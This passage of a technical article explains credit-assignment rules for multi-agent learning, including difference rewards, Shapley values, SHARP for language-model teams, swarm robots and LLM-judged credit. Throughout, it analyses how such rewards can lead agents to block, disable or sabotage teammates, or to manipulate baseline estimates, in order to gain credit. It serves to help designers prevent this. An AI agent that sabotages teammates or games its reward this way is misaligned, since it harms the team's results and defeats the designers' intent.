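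The difference reward removed only the agent's own visit and left the followers where they were. Leaders that maximised this reward produced the worst possible result for the group when the payoffs were designed to be as unfavourable as possible.

For example, suppose that a leader and its two followers are worth 5 to the group if they all go on Monday and 10 if they all go on Tuesday. Without the leader, the followers would be worth 0 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday. The leader's difference reward is then 5 on Monday and only 1 on Tuesday, so it chooses Monday. The subtraction goes wrong as it did when the designer deleted A's deliveries from the record. The leader's choice determines which night the followers go, so it also changes the amount subtracted.

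The experimenters fixed this by treating each leader and its two followers as a single unit, removing all three together to calculate their contribution, and giving them the same reward. The groups then reached the best result. The experimenters also tried an algorithm that began with random groups of three and, after 500 weeks, regrouped the agents whose choices were most closely correlated. Performance rose to the best level almost at once. However, they told the algorithm that every group had three members, and followers that always copy their leader are easy to detect. Occasional interference, such as a robot blocking a doorway once an hour, would be much harder to detect.

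Under the general rule in Wolpert and colleagues' theory, if an agent's early behaviour affects what others do later, the designer has to calculate the second term with fixed values in place of everything that behaviour affects, including the others' later actions. In the delivery example, A can affect all of B's deliveries, so the designer would have to replace those as well. The second term would then be zero, and A's difference reward would be the team reward. It would still fall by three when A blocks, but it would no longer be any easier to learn from.

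### The Shapley value

Marginal contribution depends on who else is present. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the group. If v(S) is what a set of agents S achieves, agent i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

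where the sum covers every set S that does not include i. With two agents there are only two orders, so

φ_A = ½·v(A) + ½·[ v(A and B) − v(B) ].

Two delivery agents, A and B, can each deliver 10 items alone and 20 together, so each has a Shapley value of 10. If A blocks B whenever both are present, the pair delivers 17 and both values fall to 8.5. A loses 1.5 points, half as much as under the difference reward, and B also loses 1.5 although it did not block A.

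Some agent has to bear the loss because Shapley values always add up to the group's total, a property that *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists as "efficiency". Difference rewards need not add up to the total. If a job worth 10 needs both agents, each has a difference reward of 10 and a Shapley value of 5. An employer dividing real money would need shares that add up to the total, but a designer who only wants a training signal would not.

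Shapley values are not factored in general, because half of A's value in a pair depends on how well A would do alone. Suppose A adopts a way of working that would raise what it would produce alone from 10 items to 12 but gets in B's way, so that the pair delivers 19 items instead of 20. A's Shapley value rises from 10 to 10.5, while its difference reward falls from 10 to 9. Training A on its Shapley value would therefore reward it for getting in B's way, even though the pair delivers less.

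### Credit in a team of language models

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes the use of Shapley credit to train teams of language models as an open challenge. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a method for doing so called SHARP. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out by searching the web or running code. All of them are copies of one small language model with different prompts. Each agent's reward has three parts:

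1. Every agent receives the same reward if the final answer is correct.
2. Each worker receives a marginal credit. The method hides the worker's contribution, produces a new final answer, and subtracts the new score from the original one. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive credits.
3. Each agent receives a small reward for valid use of its tools.

The first two parts have equal weight, and the third has about a ninth as much. The paper gives the full Shapley formula, but it calculates credit as a difference reward, because it removes one worker at a time from the complete team. If two workers independently find the same correct answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive zero credit.

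The main test used 200 questions that each required several steps of reasoning.

| Agents that received marginal credit | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 47.00% |
| Planner only | 47.60% |
| Workers only | 48.00% |
| Planner and workers | 50.76% |

The full method gained 3.76 percentage points, or seven to eight of the 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this test alone is weak evidence of an improvement. On three other question sets not used in training, the full method beat the strongest comparison method by 2.05, 1.03 and 0.19 points. The consistent direction of these gains is stronger evidence than the size of any one of them.

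The share of harmful worker calls, in which hiding the worker would have improved the score, fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. This is the closest measurement of whether agents lower one another's output. However, a worker counts as harmful here if its contribution made the answer wrong, whether or not the worker benefited. With the full method, about 83% of calls made no difference to the score, perhaps partly because of duplicated work.

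Credit based on marginal contribution depends on how the group's result is scored, and a flawed score can penalise an agent for being right. In one of the paper's examples of a harmful worker, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly found that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that no formal parties existed yet. The team repeated this in its answer, but the method still classed the worker as harmful.

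### Rewards that a robot can measure itself

A robot in a swarm usually cannot see the group's result or calculate what it would have been without that robot. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) uses a reward based on time instead. In its simulations, robots collect pucks and carry them to a base. Whenever another robot comes too close, a robot chooses how to avoid it. The robot measures how long the encounter lasts (C) and how long it then works undisturbed until the next one (P).

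The self-interested version of the reward is P − C. The version based on marginal contribution is

Δ = βP − αC − (n − 1)(α + β)C̄,

where n is the number of robots, C̄ is the average time that the others lose, and α and β set how costly delays are and how valuable working time is. The last term charges a robot for delaying its teammates.

Suppose two robots meet in a doorway, and α and β are both 1. One of them will work undisturbed for 10 seconds afterwards whatever it does. If it pushes through, it loses 2 seconds and its teammate loses 8. If the robots take turns, each loses 5 seconds.

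| | Self-interested reward | Reward based on marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes through | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 − 2 × 8 = −8 |
| Takes turns | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 − 2 × 5 = −5 |

The self-interested reward favours pushing through, and the other reward favours taking turns.

Shtossel and Kaminka compared the two rewards with two learning methods, using teams of 4 to 36 robots in three arenas. The first method learned a separate response to each of the 256 combinations of readings from a robot's eight sensors. Robots using this method collected far fewer pucks with the self-interested reward than with the other. The second method used eight small learners, one for each sensor, and combined their recommendations. Robots using it did about equally well with either reward, which Shtossel and Kaminka cannot explain.

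The result with the first method is the best evidence so far that rewarding robots for their effect on others can prevent losses in a crowded space. But the experiment tested interference more than blocking for credit, because the rewards depended on time rather than on who delivered each puck, and the experiment did not record whether any robot gained from delaying another.

The robots also have to estimate C̄ because they cannot read one another's clocks. If the estimate leaves out the detours that a parked robot can cause without a collision, the reward does not account for that harm.

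### Disabling a teammate first

The following argument and its invented example do not come from any of these papers. A job is worth 10 to the group, and either agent A or agent B can finish it alone. Each agent's difference reward is 10 − 10 = 0, because the other would have finished the job anyway. By symmetry, each has a Shapley value of 5.

Suppose that A first disables B and then finishes the job. If the designer measures credit only after A has disabled B, B can achieve nothing alone, so A's marginal contribution is 10 whether it joins first or second. A therefore receives 10 under both rules. If the designer measures credit from the start, disabling B does not change A's credit, because without A, B would have remained able to work and would have finished the job.

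| | A's difference reward | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves B alone | 0 | 5 |
| A disables B, credit measured from the start | 0 | 5 |
| A disables B, credit measured afterwards | 10 | 10 |

A reward for marginal contribution can encourage an agent to make itself indispensable by obstructing the others. To prevent this, the designer has to measure each agent's contribution against the situation before any obstruction.

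Even then, the rules in this example leave A indifferent to disabling B, because the group gets its 10 points either way. If disabling B delayed the job and reduced its value to 9, A's difference reward measured from the start would be −1 and its Shapley value would be 4.5. If both were measured after B was disabled, A would still receive 9 under either rule. A designer who also cares about keeping B working has to include B's condition in the group's result.

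The problem can arise even if nobody deliberately chooses a late starting point. Many training methods give credit for each action separately, starting from the situation in which the agent takes it. Disabling B then earns A nothing immediately, since the job will still get done. But A's next action, finishing the job, earns 10 instead of 0. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so A would learn to disable B. A method that judged each action only by its own difference reward would not credit disabling B with those 10 points.

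SHARP hides one worker's contribution but keeps what the others did. If one worker corrupted a file that a second worker needed, the second worker's failure would stay in the record even when SHARP hid the first worker's contribution. The first worker could then receive full credit for an answer that either could have found. The paper does not report such a case, and its workers had little opportunity to sabotage one another. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) lists recent ways to estimate credit, including replays with a fixed context and reruns with an agent removed. A replay with a fixed context keeps any damage the agent did before the replay starts, but rerunning the whole task without the agent prevents that damage.

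### Credit judged by a language model

Instead of calculating what would have happened without an agent, a designer can ask a language model whether the agent helped. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, call their version of this LCA. They show the model descriptions of the situation before and after an action, from the point of view of one agent. The model decides whether the action helped the team, on the assumption that the teammate will do the best thing. Its answers train a scoring function σ, and the agent's reward for a step is

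σ(situation after) − σ(situation before),

or zero if the agent stood still.

Lin and colleagues designed LCA partly to prevent lazy agents, and tested it on three tasks. In one, two agents had to press two switches to unlock a door. In another, one agent cleared rubble so that a second could reach and heal victims. In the third, five pistons had to push a ball. In each task, agents with rewards from at least one of the language models learned much faster than agents with a team reward, although each result comes from only three training runs.

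Rewards based on marginal contribution may push agents to act even when they have nothing useful to do. Lin and colleagues plotted the healer's rewards over one episode in the rubble task. At two points, the healer received a penalty when it did "nothing special" while its teammate made significant progress. They interpret this as a way to prevent laziness. However, the healer sometimes has to wait for its teammate to clear a path. If it could not have done anything more useful at those moments, its marginal contribution was zero and the penalty was a mistake.

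Such a penalty could also motivate blocking, because an agent that loses points when only its teammate progresses can avoid the loss by holding the teammate up. The healer had no obvious way to do this, and one episode is not enough to show how common the penalties were.

It is uncertain how LCA would treat an agent that disables its teammate. The language model might penalise the sabotage, since it is prompted to rate whether the action helps the team. But its rating must also assume that the teammate will do the best thing, which a disabled teammate cannot do. The form of the reward provides some protection, because the rewards of an agent that never stands still add up to the final score minus the initial score. The agent therefore gains nothing from an indirect route unless that route ends in a better-rated situation. A model that rated "I finished the job" above "my teammate finished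 the job" would restore the incentive to disable the teammate. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the model rates both endings equally.

### The cost and error of imagining the alternative

All of these methods have to estimate outcomes that did not happen, and the amount of computation depends on the rule. For ten agents, exact difference rewards require one run with everyone and ten runs that each leave out one agent. Exact Shapley values require results for all 1,024 groups, including the empty one. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) says that Shapley credit often takes too much computation, and that simpler comparisons also do when the models write long texts. Its method reuses answers that the team has already generated where it can. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* assigns credit to individual actions rather than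 agents, and estimates it from a sample of alternative runs.

SHARP took about twice as long to train as the same system without marginal credit, at 1,345 seconds per batch instead of 684. The trained team wrote about 9% less text per question, which later made up for some of the extra training time.

A rerun can also add more noise than it removes. The figure of 8 runs of each kind for a team of ten applies when the rerun repeats the same random events, such as the same orders arriving at the same times. If the rerun has new random events, its variation adds to that of the original run, and the agent needs about 152 runs of each kind, almost twice the 80 it needs with a plain team reward.

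The choice of default also matters because it affects how much noise the reward cancels. A designer could compare A's behaviour with A being absent, standing still or acting as it does on average. Each default gives a factored reward if it does not depend on what A actually did. In Tumer and Wolpert's experiment, 100 agents had to choose a set of faulty devices whose errors cancelled out. A reward that compared each agent's action with its average action worked best, while agents with a team reward did worse than a simple search.

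Errors unrelated to the agent's behaviour slow learning, but errors the agent can influence are more serious. Suppose the designer estimates what B would deliver alone from B's average deliveries over the past week. If A blocks B all week, the estimate falls from 10 to 6 and A's difference reward later rises to 17 − 6 = 11, so A again has an incentive to block. The designer could instead measure B's output on days when A is switched off. Some deliveries would be lost, but A could not lower the estimate.
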